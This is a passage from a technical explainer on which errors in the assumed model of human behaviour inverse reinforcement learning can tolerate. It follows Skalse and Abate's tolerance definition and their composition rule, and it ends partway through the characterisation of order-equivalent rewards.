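# Which errors in the model of human behaviour inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

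## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and three models of the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is to find the reward function behind observed behaviour, such as a log of the routes that drivers took. Economists do something similar when they infer people's preferences from their purchases. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how econometricians independently arrived at nearly the same mathematics. The largest application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and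 improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

Inferring a reward from behaviour always requires an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. A driver who takes the slow road may enjoy the view or may have missed a turning, and the recorded route is the same in both cases. In practice the assumption is always somewhat wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out which errors in the assumption spoil the inferred reward and which are harmless. It brings together several earlier papers from their group at Oxford.

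### The decision process

Their setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain world. It has finite sets of states and actions, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1. When the agent takes action a in state s, the transition function τ gives the probability of each next state s′, and the agent receives the reward R(s, a, s′). A reward t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now.

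Many papers let the reward depend only on the state and action. This is enough in a single environment, because replacing R(s, a, s′) with its average over the next states leaves every expected total reward unchanged. But the average depends on the transition function τ, so two rewards with the same average in one environment can have different averages in another. Skalse and Abate therefore let the reward depend on the next state as well.

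A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Its expected return is the discounted reward it collects on average:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Sorting all policies by J, including the ones that choose at random, gives the policy ordering. The optimal action value Q∗(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. It satisfies a recursion, in which the expectation runs over the next state s′:

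Q∗(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′) ]

An action is optimal in a state if no other action there has a higher Q∗, and a policy is optimal if it takes only optimal actions.

A world with one state and three actions, with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, illustrates most of this. Every action returns the agent to the same state, and γ is 0.9. Always taking the first action earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. The optimal action values are 10, 9.5 and 9, since each is the immediate reward plus 9 from acting optimally afterwards. A policy that takes the first action with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂ has expected return 10(p₁ + 0.5p₂). Always taking the second action therefore earns 5, and so does choosing among the three with equal probability. These returns are equal only because the second reward is exactly midway between the other two. If it were 0.6, always taking the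 second action would earn 6 and choosing with equal probability would earn about 5.33. The policy ordering therefore depends on how the rewards are spaced as well as on which is largest, and a learner must get the spacing right to recover it.

### Two uses for an inferred reward

In the inverse problem, R is unknown. An algorithm, called the learner, observes the policy of a demonstrator with reward R and has to infer R from it. Skalse and Abate assume that the learner sees the whole policy, including the probability of every action in every state, as if it had unlimited data. Real data sets are finite, but this idealisation removes sampling noise and leaves only the error from a wrong assumption about the demonstrator and the ambiguity from several rewards producing the same behaviour.

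One use for an inferred reward is imitation. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) considers tasks such as driving, which an expert can demonstrate but where it is hard to write down exactly how to trade one aim against another. The reward is then only a means to a good policy, so if the car drives well, it does not matter whether the inferred reward matches the expert's own. Rawat and Rust point out that a learner can imitate an expert by matching the totals of a few measured features of the expert's behaviour, and that many different rewards are compatible with that match.

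The other use is to find out what somebody wants. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) calls this reward learning, and gives the example of a poker program that plays better against flawed human opponents once it has learned how they value money and particular hands. Rawat and Rust give a weightier example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The tax had varied so little that past data could not show how people would respond to a lower rate, so economists estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate rates the country had never tried. A reward that fits all past behaviour can still wrongly predict how people would respond to a new rate.

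Only the second use needs the true reward, or at least one that agrees with it in the respects that matter. The distinction is less clear when an imitator has to act in a changed environment, because imitation then also depends on what the expert was trying to achieve. Skalse and Abate (2023) were mainly concerned with the second use when they first asked, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, how wrong the assumption about the demonstrator can be.

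### The three standard models

A demonstrator model is a function that takes a reward and returns the policy a person with that reward would follow. Skalse and Abate call it a behavioural model. The function also depends on the environment, so a learner that is wrong about the transition function τ, or about how steeply the person discounts the future, also has a wrong demonstrator model. Most published algorithms use one of three demonstrator models.

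The oldest model assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, so π(a | s) > 0 only if a maximises Q∗(s, a). Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem this way and characterised the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. When several actions tie for best, the model does not specify how often the demonstrator takes each, and Skalse and Abate look only at which actions occur. In the three-action world, an optimal demonstrator always takes the first action. The learner can infer only that the first reward is the largest, so (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5) both fit. The model also does not allow for mistakes, so if the demonstrator sometimes takes the second action, the learner must conclude that it is exactly as good as the first.

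Boltzmann rationality, which Ramachandran and Amir brought into the field, makes room for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q∗(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q∗(s, a′))

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the policy approaches an optimal one. (Skalse and Abate call β a temperature, but Ramachandran and Amir use that term for its inverse.) According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), this model is the standard account of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train AI systems on people's comparisons between outputs.

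We set β = 1 for the three-action demonstrator. Every action value includes the same 9, which cancels out of the formula, so we can use the rewards in place of Q∗.

| Action | True reward | exp(reward) | Probability | Log-probability | Log-probability minus that of the third action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.718 | 0.506 | −0.680 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.307 | −1.180 | 0.5 |
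| Third | 0 | 1 | 0.186 | −1.680 | 0 |

A learner that knows β can run the table backwards. It observes the probabilities, takes logarithms, and gets the three rewards, each lower by the same 1.680. Nothing in the behaviour reveals that constant, so the learner fixes it by convention, here by setting the third reward to zero. The constant is harmless, since adding the same amount to every reward raises the return of every policy equally. In larger worlds the same step gives, for each state, the differences between action values:

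log π(a | s) − log π(a′ | s) = β (Q∗(s, a) − Q∗(s, a′))

An optimal demonstrator's choices reveal only which action is best. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator sometimes chooses worse actions by mistake, and how often it does so lets us infer how much better the best action is.

The third model, maximum causal entropy, comes from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. In the form that Skalse and Abate use, the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

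E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

Here H is the Shannon entropy of the action probabilities, which is zero when the choice is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. The entropy weight α sets how much the bonus counts. Exactly one policy maximises this objective. To find it, one first solves for a "soft" version of the action values:

Qˢᵒᶠᵗ(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ α log Σₐ′ exp( Qˢᵒᶠᵗ(s′, a′) / α ) ]

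The demonstrator then takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Qˢᵒᶠᵗ(s, a) / α). Ziebart and colleagues note that replacing the log-sum with an ordinary maximum gives the usual method for finding an optimal policy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that for α = 1 the log-sum is at least as large as the maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions.

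### How the two noisy models differ

In the three-action world, the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy policies coincide whenever β = 1/α, because every action leads to the same future and the value of that future cancels. They differ once actions lead to different futures. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes but values each action as though all its later choices will be perfect. A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator takes its own later randomness into account and prefers situations in which that randomness loses little reward.

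Suppose a traveller chooses between two roads and then makes one last choice among three actions. The actions are worth 1, 0 and 0 at the end of the left road, and 0.8 each at the end of the right road. With no discounting and with β and α set to 1, the ordinary recursion gives the roads values of 1 and 0.8, so the Boltzmann-rational traveller goes left 55 per cent of the time. The left road is the worse choice for this traveller, who will then pick the best action only 58 per cent of the time and earn 0.58 on average, compared with a certain 0.8 on the right. The maximum-causal-entropy traveller goes right 59 per cent of the time, because the soft values are 1.55 for the left road and 1.90 for the right. Skalse and Abate make a similar point with trains, where someone with limited planning ability may well prefer a direct service to a slightly faster route that depends on catching every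 connection.

It is less clear why anyone would value randomness for its own sake, and the economists Rawat and Rust are sceptical. Economists derive the same formulas without that assumption. In their model, the person always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a passing preference that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that if these preferences follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the action probabilities are identical to those of the entropy model, so nobody can distinguish the two models using records of states and actions. The entropy model's usefulness therefore does not depend on people valuing randomness.

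The entropy model also shows that a perfect fit to the behaviour is no evidence that the inferred reward is the true one. For any policy π that gives every action some probability, we can set the reward to log π(a | s) and α to 1. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the log-sum term is zero and the model returns exactly π. This works however the demonstrator really chose actions.

### Wrong models and usable rewards

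None of the three models describes people accurately. All of them discount the future at a constant rate, whereas a large body of behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, at a rate that falls as the delay grows. The models rank prospects by expected reward, but people are often sensitive to risk. The models also assume that the demonstrator knows how the environment works, yet Rawat and Rust cite evidence that even professional tennis players serve suboptimally because they misjudge their chances. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that Boltzmann rationality describes a failure to optimise and is not by itself a model of someone who is still learning or exploring. Algorithms also usually treat β as one fixed number, which implies that people are equally reliable about everything. Researchers have built better models for several of these cases,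 but Skalse and Abate observe that a complete model would amount to solving much of cognitive science, and they do not expect any model of human behaviour to be free of error outside very narrow domains.

Even with three actions, some errors do much more damage than others. Suppose the learner always assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. If the demonstrator's β is actually 2, the learner infers (2, 1, 0), which is twice the true reward and ranks every policy correctly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same observation about the entropy model, where a wrong guess about the expert's randomness only rescales the reward. Now suppose the demonstrator takes the best action 70 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. The learner infers (1.54, 0, 0). This reward still ranks the best action first, but it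 rates the second no higher than the third, so the learner would wrongly prefer picking at random to always taking the second. If the demonstrator took the second action most often, out of habit, the learner would be wrong even about which action is best. The learner's model is wrong in all three cases, and the learner cannot tell from the behaviour which case it is in.

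## What it means for a model to tolerate an error

To sort the harmless errors from the harmful ones, Skalse and Abate reduce the learner to a single property. The demonstrator has a true reward R∗ and turns it into a policy through the true model g, so the learner observes g(R∗). The learner assumes a model f, which may or may not equal g, and settles on some reward R_H that would have produced the same policy under f:

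f(R_H) = g(R∗)

We call every reward that satisfies this equation a fitting reward. In the three cases at the end of the last section, f was the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, and g was different each time.

This picture leaves out how an algorithm searches for a fitting reward, so a result about f holds for every algorithm that assumes f. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) introduced this abstract learner in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, for the case where f and g are the same. The learner has unlimited data, but in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) assume that algorithms behave similarly with a large enough finite amount.

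### What a correct model leaves open

Even a learner with the right model usually cannot recover R∗ exactly, because several rewards lead to the same policy. The invariance partition of f, written Am(f), groups together all rewards that f maps to the same policy. In the three-action world, the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 puts (1, 0.5, 0) and (2, 1.5, 1) in one group, since they differ only by a constant, and (2, 1, 0) in another. The optimality model puts all three in the same group, along with every other reward that makes the first action the only best one.

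Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. We describe that use with a second partition, P, which groups rewards that would serve it equally well. P groups order-equivalent rewards if the use requires the whole policy ordering, and optimum-equivalent rewards if it requires only the best policies. If the goal is to compute some other quantity h from the reward, the natural choice is P = Am(h).

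A correct model is good enough for the purpose if no group of Am(f) straddles two groups of P:

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies R₁ ≡ R₂

The symbol ≡ means that two rewards are in the same group of P. When the implication holds, Am(f) refines P, written Am(f) ⪯ P. In the three-action world, the Boltzmann-rational partition refines the policy-ordering partition, because rewards in the same Boltzmann-rational group differ only by an added constant, which does not change how they order policies. The optimality partition does not refine it, because (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5) produce the same optimal behaviour but order the other policies differently.

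Processing data further cannot reduce its ambiguity about the reward. If we can compute g(R) from f(R), then g also fails to separate any two rewards that f fails to separate. For example, we can identify the best actions from a Boltzmann-rational policy because they are the most probable ones. Boltzmann-rational behaviour is therefore at least as informative about the reward as optimal behaviour. Skalse and colleagues use this relation to place data sources and applications in a single order. If the action values Q∗ are too ambiguous for some purpose, so is any policy that a demonstrator computes from them.

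### The four conditions

Skalse and Abate now define when f tolerates g, relative to a partition P (their own phrase is that f is "P-robust to misspecification with g"). There are four conditions, which we name for later use:

1. Correctness: if f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ ≡ R₂.
2. Coverage: f can produce every policy that g can produce.
3. Sufficiency: Am(f) ⪯ P.
4. Difference: f ≠ g.

The definition's main condition is correctness, which requires every reward R₁ that fits the data to be equivalent to the true reward R₂, whatever R₂ is. The difference condition only ensures that there is an error to tolerate. Without it, f could equal g, and the definition would then reduce to sufficiency.

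The definition requires coverage because the equation f(R_H) = g(R∗) may have no solution. If a learner assumes a deterministic policy but observes a random one, no reward fits, and the result depends on the algorithm. Without coverage, some very bad models would also count as tolerant. For example, if f is Boltzmann-rational and the demonstrator always takes the worst action, f(R₁) = g(R₂) never holds, because f gives every action some probability. Correctness then holds vacuously, but a real algorithm would still return some reward, most likely one that ranks the worst action first.

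Skalse and Abate suggest that coverage can often be dropped, because a sensible algorithm would treat an action it never observes as merely rare. This works for some purposes. If a demonstrator in the three-action world always takes the first action, a learner that gives the other two the same tiny probability will correctly infer that the first is best. But it will also infer that the second is no better than the third, so it will get the policy ordering wrong.

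Sufficiency is harder to justify, because the data come from g and it is not obvious why f has to work on data from f. Skalse and Abate give an example with four rewards, where R₁ ≡ R₂ and R₃ ≡ R₄, but R₂ ≢ R₃.

| True reward | Policy under f | Policy under g |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ | π₁ | π₁ |
| R₂ | π₂ | π₁ |
| R₃ | π₂ | π₃ |
| R₄ | π₃ | π₃ |

f and g agree on all other rewards, and we can suppose that f causes no confusion there. A learner that assumes f and observes the policies of g never encounters π₂. From π₁ it infers R₁, which is acceptable whether the truth is R₁ or R₂, and from π₃ it infers R₄, which is acceptable for the same reason. The learner therefore always infers an acceptable reward, even though its model is wrong. If the demonstrator followed f, however, the learner could observe π₂ and would be unable to tell R₂ from R₃.

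Skalse and Abate exclude such cases because the learner is correct only by luck. Somebody would have to design g specifically to avoid the blind spots of f. Excluding them seems reasonable for a general guarantee, but it means that some negative results follow from the definition alone. A model that is too ambiguous counts as tolerating no errors, even in the odd case where a learner using it would do fine.

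### The composition rule

Checking correctness directly would mean comparing every pair of rewards. Skalse and Abate instead give a rule that produces the complete list of tolerated models, using a function t that takes a reward and returns another reward.

Suppose that f satisfies sufficiency. Then f tolerates g exactly when f ≠ g and there is a function t such that

g(R) = f(t(R)) and t(R) ≡ R, for every reward R.

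The first equation is usually written g = f ∘ t. The proof is short and uses each of the conditions.

We first assume that f tolerates g. By coverage, f can produce the policy g(R) for any reward R, so some reward R′ satisfies f(R′) = g(R). Choosing one such R′ for each R and calling it t(R) defines a function t with g = f ∘ t. Since f(t(R)) = g(R), correctness gives t(R) ≡ R. The definition of tolerance also requires f ≠ g.

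Now assume that f ≠ g, that g = f ∘ t, and that t(R) ≡ R for every R. Difference and sufficiency hold by assumption. Coverage holds because every policy that g produces is f(t(R)) for some R, so f produces it from the reward t(R). For correctness, suppose that f(R₁) = g(R₂). Then f(R₁) = f(t(R₂)), and sufficiency gives R₁ ≡ t(R₂). Since t(R₂) ≡ R₂, it follows that R₁ ≡ R₂, which completes the proof.

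In other words, a tolerated demonstrator behaves exactly as the learner would expect if the reward were altered in a way that makes no difference to the purpose. Equivalently, f tolerates the true model if and only if, for every reward R, the true model returns a policy that f assigns to some reward in the same group of P as R.

A demonstrator with β = 2 acts as one with β = 1 would for twice the reward, so t(R) = 2R. Doubling the reward preserves the policy ordering, so the learner's model tolerates the error. The function t may also treat each reward differently. If the demonstrator's β is 2 for one reward and 5 for another, t doubles the first and multiplies the second by five, and the model tolerates this error too.

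Whether a model tolerates an error always depends on P. For the demonstrator who takes the best action 70 per cent of the time, t keeps the best action the same but changes the spacing. The Boltzmann-rational model in the three-action world therefore tolerates this demonstrator if P groups rewards by their optimal policies, but not if P groups them by their policy ordering.

A similar idea appears in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which represents an imperfect expert as one who perfectly follows an altered reward. This reward must be close to the true one, whereas the composition rule allows any distance within a group of P. The same altered reward must also explain the expert's behaviour in every environment under study. These requirements allow a bound on the reward that the expert loses through error. If the expert's randomness differs from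 what the learner assumes, the loss grows at most with the square of the relative mismatch.

### One bad reward is enough

The definition covers every possible reward, so if f misleads the learner for even one true reward, f does not tolerate g, however unlikely anyone is to have that reward.

The way demonstrators break ties shows how strict this requirement is. Suppose again that the demonstrator takes a best action 70 per cent of the time. When two of three actions tie for best, a natural rule is to split the 70 per cent equally between them, so each gets 35 per cent and the third gets 30. The learner then correctly infers that the two are equally good and better than the third. But suppose the demonstrator always favours whichever tied action comes first on a list. With true reward (1, 1, 0), it takes the first action 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 15 per cent, and the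 learner infers (1.54, 0, 0). The second action is optimal under the true reward but not under the inferred one, so the two rewards have different sets of optimal policies. Tolerance fails because of this tie, even though exact ties are rare and the policy the learner would recommend is optimal under the true reward.

Some theories of behaviour allow several policies for the same reward. Skalse and Abate suggest saying that f tolerates such a theory when it tolerates every function that picks one of the allowed policies for each reward. The learner then does not need to know how the person breaks ties. The Boltzmann-rational model does not tolerate the theory "takes some best action 70 per cent of the time", because that theory allows the rule that favours the first action on the list, which the model does not tolerate.

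A failure of tolerance can come from one unusual reward, and a reward that is wrong for one purpose may be right for another. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises Skalse and Abate's first paper as showing that a wrong model almost always produces a wrong reward, but their definition does not measure how often a learner goes wrong. Some failures are much more widespread, though. Skalse and Abate argue that errors about the environment, such as a wrong discount factor, cause problems for every true reward.

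### What follows from the definition

One might hope that a well-chosen wrong model could extract more from the data than the right one. For a fixed partition, it cannot. Suppose that f tolerates g, and take two rewards with g(R₁) = g(R₂). By coverage, there is some R₃ with f(R₃) equal to this common policy. Correctness then gives R₃ ≡ R₁ and R₃ ≡ R₂, so R₁ ≡ R₂. Hence Am(g) ⪯ P, which means that a learner that knew g would also have succeeded. If the true behaviour does not contain enough information for the purpose, no mistaken assumption can supply it. The argument never uses sufficiency, so it holds even for models as contrived as the one in the four-reward example. (It does need exact equivalence, and it weakens once we allow a measured amount of error.)

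Tolerance is also mutual when f and g can produce exactly the same set of policies. Correctness and difference still hold if we swap the two models, coverage holds both ways, and we have just seen that g satisfies sufficiency. So if a learner that assumes β = 1 tolerates a demonstrator with β = 2, a learner that assumes β = 2 tolerates a demonstrator with β = 1. Models with the same set of possible policies therefore form families whose members all tolerate one another.

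When two models produce different sets of policies, one can tolerate the other without the reverse being true. With ties split equally, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates the 70-per-cent demonstrator with respect to optimal policies, but the 70-per-cent model does not tolerate the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. If a learner assumes the 70-per-cent model and observes probabilities of 51, 31 and 19 per cent, no reward fits, because the model never produces those probabilities.

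The composition rule also implies that a model sufficient for P tolerates some error exactly when it assigns different policies to some rewards that are equivalent under P. If Am(f) equals P, then f gives the same policy to all equivalent rewards, so f(t(R)) = f(R) for every permitted t. Composition then only gives back f, and f tolerates no error. If Am(f) is strictly finer than P, then f assigns different policies to some pair of equivalent rewards, R₁ and R₂. Swapping those two policies and leaving everything else unchanged defines a different model g, which f tolerates.

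The Boltzmann-rational model is tolerant because of this spare information. Its policies reveal the scale of the reward as well as the spacing, but the scale does not affect the policy ordering, so an error that corrupts only the scale does no harm. Skalse and Abate's result suggests that less ambiguous models are more tolerant. Among models that are sufficient for P, one that separates more rewards has more policies within each group of P, and so more ways to be wrong without doing harm. Skalse and Abate remark at one point that less ambiguous models should be less tolerant, but their explanation in the next sentences, that f can tolerate errors in "irrelevant details", agrees with their result.

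Finally, failures carry over to anything we compute from a model's output. Suppose that f does not tolerate g, although f covers g, and that some function h processes the output of both. Then h ∘ f does not tolerate h ∘ g. There are only three ways in which f can have failed:

- f and g are equal, in which case h ∘ f and h ∘ g are equal too.
- f gives two non-equivalent rewards the same output, in which case h ∘ f does as well.
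- f(R₁) = g(R₂) for two non-equivalent rewards, in which case h(f(R₁)) = h(g(R₂)).

We need coverage here because f might otherwise fail only by being unable to produce some output of g, and h could discard the feature that made that output impossible. If we show that the optimal action values Q∗ do not tolerate some error, the result implies the same for every demonstrator who chooses actions based on Q∗, including ones that nobody has modelled yet. Tolerance does not carry over in this way. The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates a wrong β for the purpose of ordering policies, but if we keep only the most probable action from each policy, we lose the spacing between action values, and no assumption about β can recover it.

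### Preferring some fitting rewards to others

So far, correctness has required every reward that fits the observed behaviour to be equivalent to the true one. But real algorithms do not select among these rewards arbitrarily, and may be biased towards simple or small ones. One could therefore object that it is unfair to count failures involving rewards the algorithm would never return.

Skalse and Abate answer this by fixing the preference in advance. Let I be a rule that picks one fitting reward for each policy, so that f(I(π)) = π. They replace correctness with the weaker requirement that I(g(R)) ≡ R for every R, and sufficiency with I(f(R)) ≡ R for every R. They prove that f tolerates g under the new definition exactly when it does under the old one.

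One direction is immediate, since if every fitting reward is acceptable, the preferred one is too. For the other, suppose first that f(R₁) = f(R₂). The learner observes the same policy in both cases and returns the same reward, which must be equivalent to both R₁ and R₂, so R₁ ≡ R₂. If two people with non-equivalent rewards behave identically, a preference cannot help, because any reward the learner picks will be wrong for at least one of them. Now suppose that f(R₁) = g(R₂). The learner's choice for this policy must be equivalent to R₁ by the new version of sufficiency and to R₂ by the new version of correctness, so again R₁ ≡ R₂.

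The argument depends on keeping sufficiency. If we change one entry in the four-reward table so that g assigns π₂ to R₂, a learner that assumes f and observes π₂ has two rewards that fit, R₂ and R₃, and only R₂ is right. The learner succeeds on all data from g if it happens to prefer R₂, and fails if it prefers R₃. So a preference can let a learner succeed with a model that would be too ambiguous even if it were correct. Skalse and Abate's definition does not count this as tolerance, because the success depends on the preference happening to match the true model.

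Preferences also matter once we measure errors instead of sorting rewards into groups. If two fitting rewards are a distance δ apart, any choice is at least δ/2 from one of them. A choice midway between them can keep the error to δ/2, while choosing one of the two risks an error of δ. Skalse and Abate expect this to change little, because the ambiguity in the models they study is mostly either zero or very large. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, think it matters more. They object that a test based on equivalence is hard to apply and, when it fails, doesn't show how severe the failure is. They propose choosing the output with the smallest worst-case loss over all fitting rewards.

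In the three-action world with γ = 0.9, suppose we know that the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives a reward between 0 and 1, and we want to estimate how much more total reward we would get by always taking the first rather than the second. The answer lies between 0 and 10. If we picked an arbitrary reward that fits the data, we could answer 0 or 10 and be wrong by up to 10, while answering 5 limits the error to 5. When the output is itself a reward, Lazzati and Metelli choose the centre of the set of rewards that fit the data, though the centre may not fit the data itself. If only two rewards fit, for instance, the point halfway between them may not. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that even the best choice can have an unacceptable worst-case error, and then the only remedies are more data or a weaker guarantee.

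### Restricting the possible rewards

Because a single bad reward can break tolerance, ruling out some rewards could change which errors a model tolerates. Many algorithms already rule some out, for example by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. To study the effect, Skalse and Abate restrict both the true reward and the learner's answer to a smaller set of rewards and apply the four conditions within it.

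According to their theorem, tolerance carries over from the full set of rewards to any subset, unless f and g are equal on that subset. Correctness and sufficiency do carry over, because a statement that holds for all pairs of rewards holds for all pairs in a subset. But coverage does not always carry over, because the subset may exclude the reward that fits the data. The published proof overlooks this possibility.

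Fixing the scale of the reward while also fixing β can turn a harmless error in β into a harmful one. Suppose that the learner assumes β = 1 and considers only rewards whose largest value is 1 and whose smallest is 0, a common way to fix the scale. The demonstrator has reward (1, 0.5, 0) and β = 2. The reward that fits is (2, 1, 0), which the learner's restriction excludes. If the learner chooses the closest allowed match by maximum likelihood, it infers (1, 0.19, 0). It would then rate picking at random well above always taking the second action, when the two are in fact equally good. The problem in this example does not arise if the set of allowed rewards contains every positive multiple of its members, as the set of weighted sums of features with unrestricted weights does.

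Conversely, suppose that f tolerates g on the smaller set, and that f is sufficient for P on the full set. Then f also tolerates, on the full set, the model that follows g on the smaller set and f outside it. Restricting the set therefore creates no new kinds of harmless error for such an f, because any g it tolerates on the smaller set matches, on that set, a model it tolerates everywhere.

Failures, by contrast, can disappear when the set of possible rewards is restricted. A failure of correctness needs a pair of non-equivalent rewards as a counterexample, and the restriction may remove every such pair. If the set contains only one reward, the learner cannot go wrong. For a less trivial example, suppose we know that exactly one of the three actions has a positive reward and the others have 0. The 70-per-cent demonstrator was harmful before because the learner lost the difference between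 the second and third actions, but now the two lower-reward actions are always equal. If the first action has reward c, the learner infers (1.54, 0, 0), which is a positive multiple of the true reward and gives the right policy ordering. This agrees with the extension result, since on this set the demonstrator is indistinguishable from a Boltzmann-rational one whose β is 1.54/c. Restrictions can also make some errors about the environment tolerable, though Skalse and Abate consider the overall picture mostly unchanged.

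A restriction helps only if it is true of the person. If the second action is actually worth half as much as the first, the 70-per-cent demonstrator still behaves the same way, so the learner infers the same reward and cannot tell from the data that the assumption was false.

Suppose the true reward belongs to the smaller set with probability at least 1 − δ, and the learner returns a fitting reward from that set whenever one exists. If f tolerates g on the set, the learner returns a reward equivalent to the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. Skalse and Abate give the example of sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere. If people's rewards are usually sparse and the algorithm looks for sparse rewards, f has to tolerate g only on the sparse ones. A preference among fitting rewards does help here, because it favours the rewards people are likely to have.

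## When two rewards rank all policies the same way

Which errors inverse reinforcement learning tolerates depends on which rewards count as equivalent, and Skalse and Abate mostly use two definitions of equivalence. Two rewards are order-equivalent (ORD) in a given environment if they rank all policies the same way, including ties. They are optimum-equivalent (OPT) if they have the same optimal policies.

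The rewards (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0.9, 0) show the difference. In the three-action world with γ = 0.9, they give these returns:

| Policy | Return under (1, 0.5, 0) | Return under (1, 0.9, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 10 | 10 |
| Always the second | 5 | 9 |
| Always the third | 0 | 0 |
| First or third, 50 per cent each | 5 | 5 |
| First 60 per cent, third 40 per cent | 6 | 6 |

Both rewards rank the three pure actions in the same order and make the first action optimal, so they are optimum-equivalent. They are not order-equivalent, because always taking the second action ties with the even mix under one reward and beats it under the other. If we compared only policies that never randomise, we could not tell the two rewards apart.

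The 60–40 mix is better than always taking the second action under one reward and worse under the other. Skalse and Abate cite a 2022 result by Skalse and others that if two rewards are not order-equivalent, and neither gives all policies the same return, then they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

Order-equivalent rewards are always optimum-equivalent. Optimum equivalence alone may not be enough, even for someone who only wants a good policy, because practical algorithms often fail to find the best one, as Skalse and colleagues point out. Suppose the true reward is (1, 0.5, 0) and the learner infers (1, 0.9, 0). If training moves from the 60–40 mix to always taking the second action and stops there, the inferred return rises from 6 to 9 while the true return falls from 6 to 5. With an order-equivalent reward, any change of policy that raises the inferred return also raises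 the true return.

### Three changes that preserve the ordering

The simplest change is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward, and therefore every return, by the same positive number. This happened when a wrong β doubled the inferred reward.

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, moves reward between earlier and later steps. We give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′. Suppose a commuter can go straight to work or stop at a café on the way. We give the café a potential of 10 and everywhere else a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, entering the café adds 9 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 10. Leaving happens one step later, so the 10 is discounted to 9 and exactly cancels the bonus.

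The same cancellation happens along any path. The added terms sum to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the potential of the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, which is minus the average potential of the starting states. Skalse and Abate also prove a converse: shaping is the only change to the reward that shifts the return of every path from a given state by the same constant.

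Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping. With γ = 0.9, giving every state a potential of −10 adds 1 to every reward and 10 to every return. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives an everyday example: someone who moves from A to B may like B or may dislike A. Liking B could mean a reward of 1 at B and 0 at A, and disliking A could mean a reward of 0 at B and −1 at A. These two rewards differ by 1 everywhere, so they rank all policies the same way.

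The third change is next-state redistribution, which alters how the reward depends on the next state without changing the expected reward of any action in any state. Suppose a bus is on time for 80 per cent of trips, and one passenger's reward is 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. Another passenger enjoys being late, and gets 0.5 for arriving on time and 2 for arriving late. Taking the bus is worth 0.8 on average to both of them. If their rewards are otherwise the same, they rank all policies identically, because a policy determines whether to take the bus but not whether the bus is late. Redistribution can also change the rewards of impossible transitions in any way, since those transitions never contribute to a return.

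We could tell the two passengers apart by asking them to compare a punctual trip with a late one. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, with Boltzmann-distributed mistakes, determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. They also consider preferences over arbitrary lotteries between whole trajectories, as in classical utility theory. Scaling and some shaping leave these preferences unchanged, but redistribution does not, except on transitions that can never occur. The policy ordering contains less information than these preferences because the environment fixes the odds of what follows each action, so policies can produce only some of the lotteries.

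### Why no other change preserves the ordering

Skalse and colleagues left it to future work to find every change that preserves the policy ordering. Skalse and Abate solved the problem in 2023 by proving that there are no changes besides these three and their combinations. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are order-equivalent if and only if

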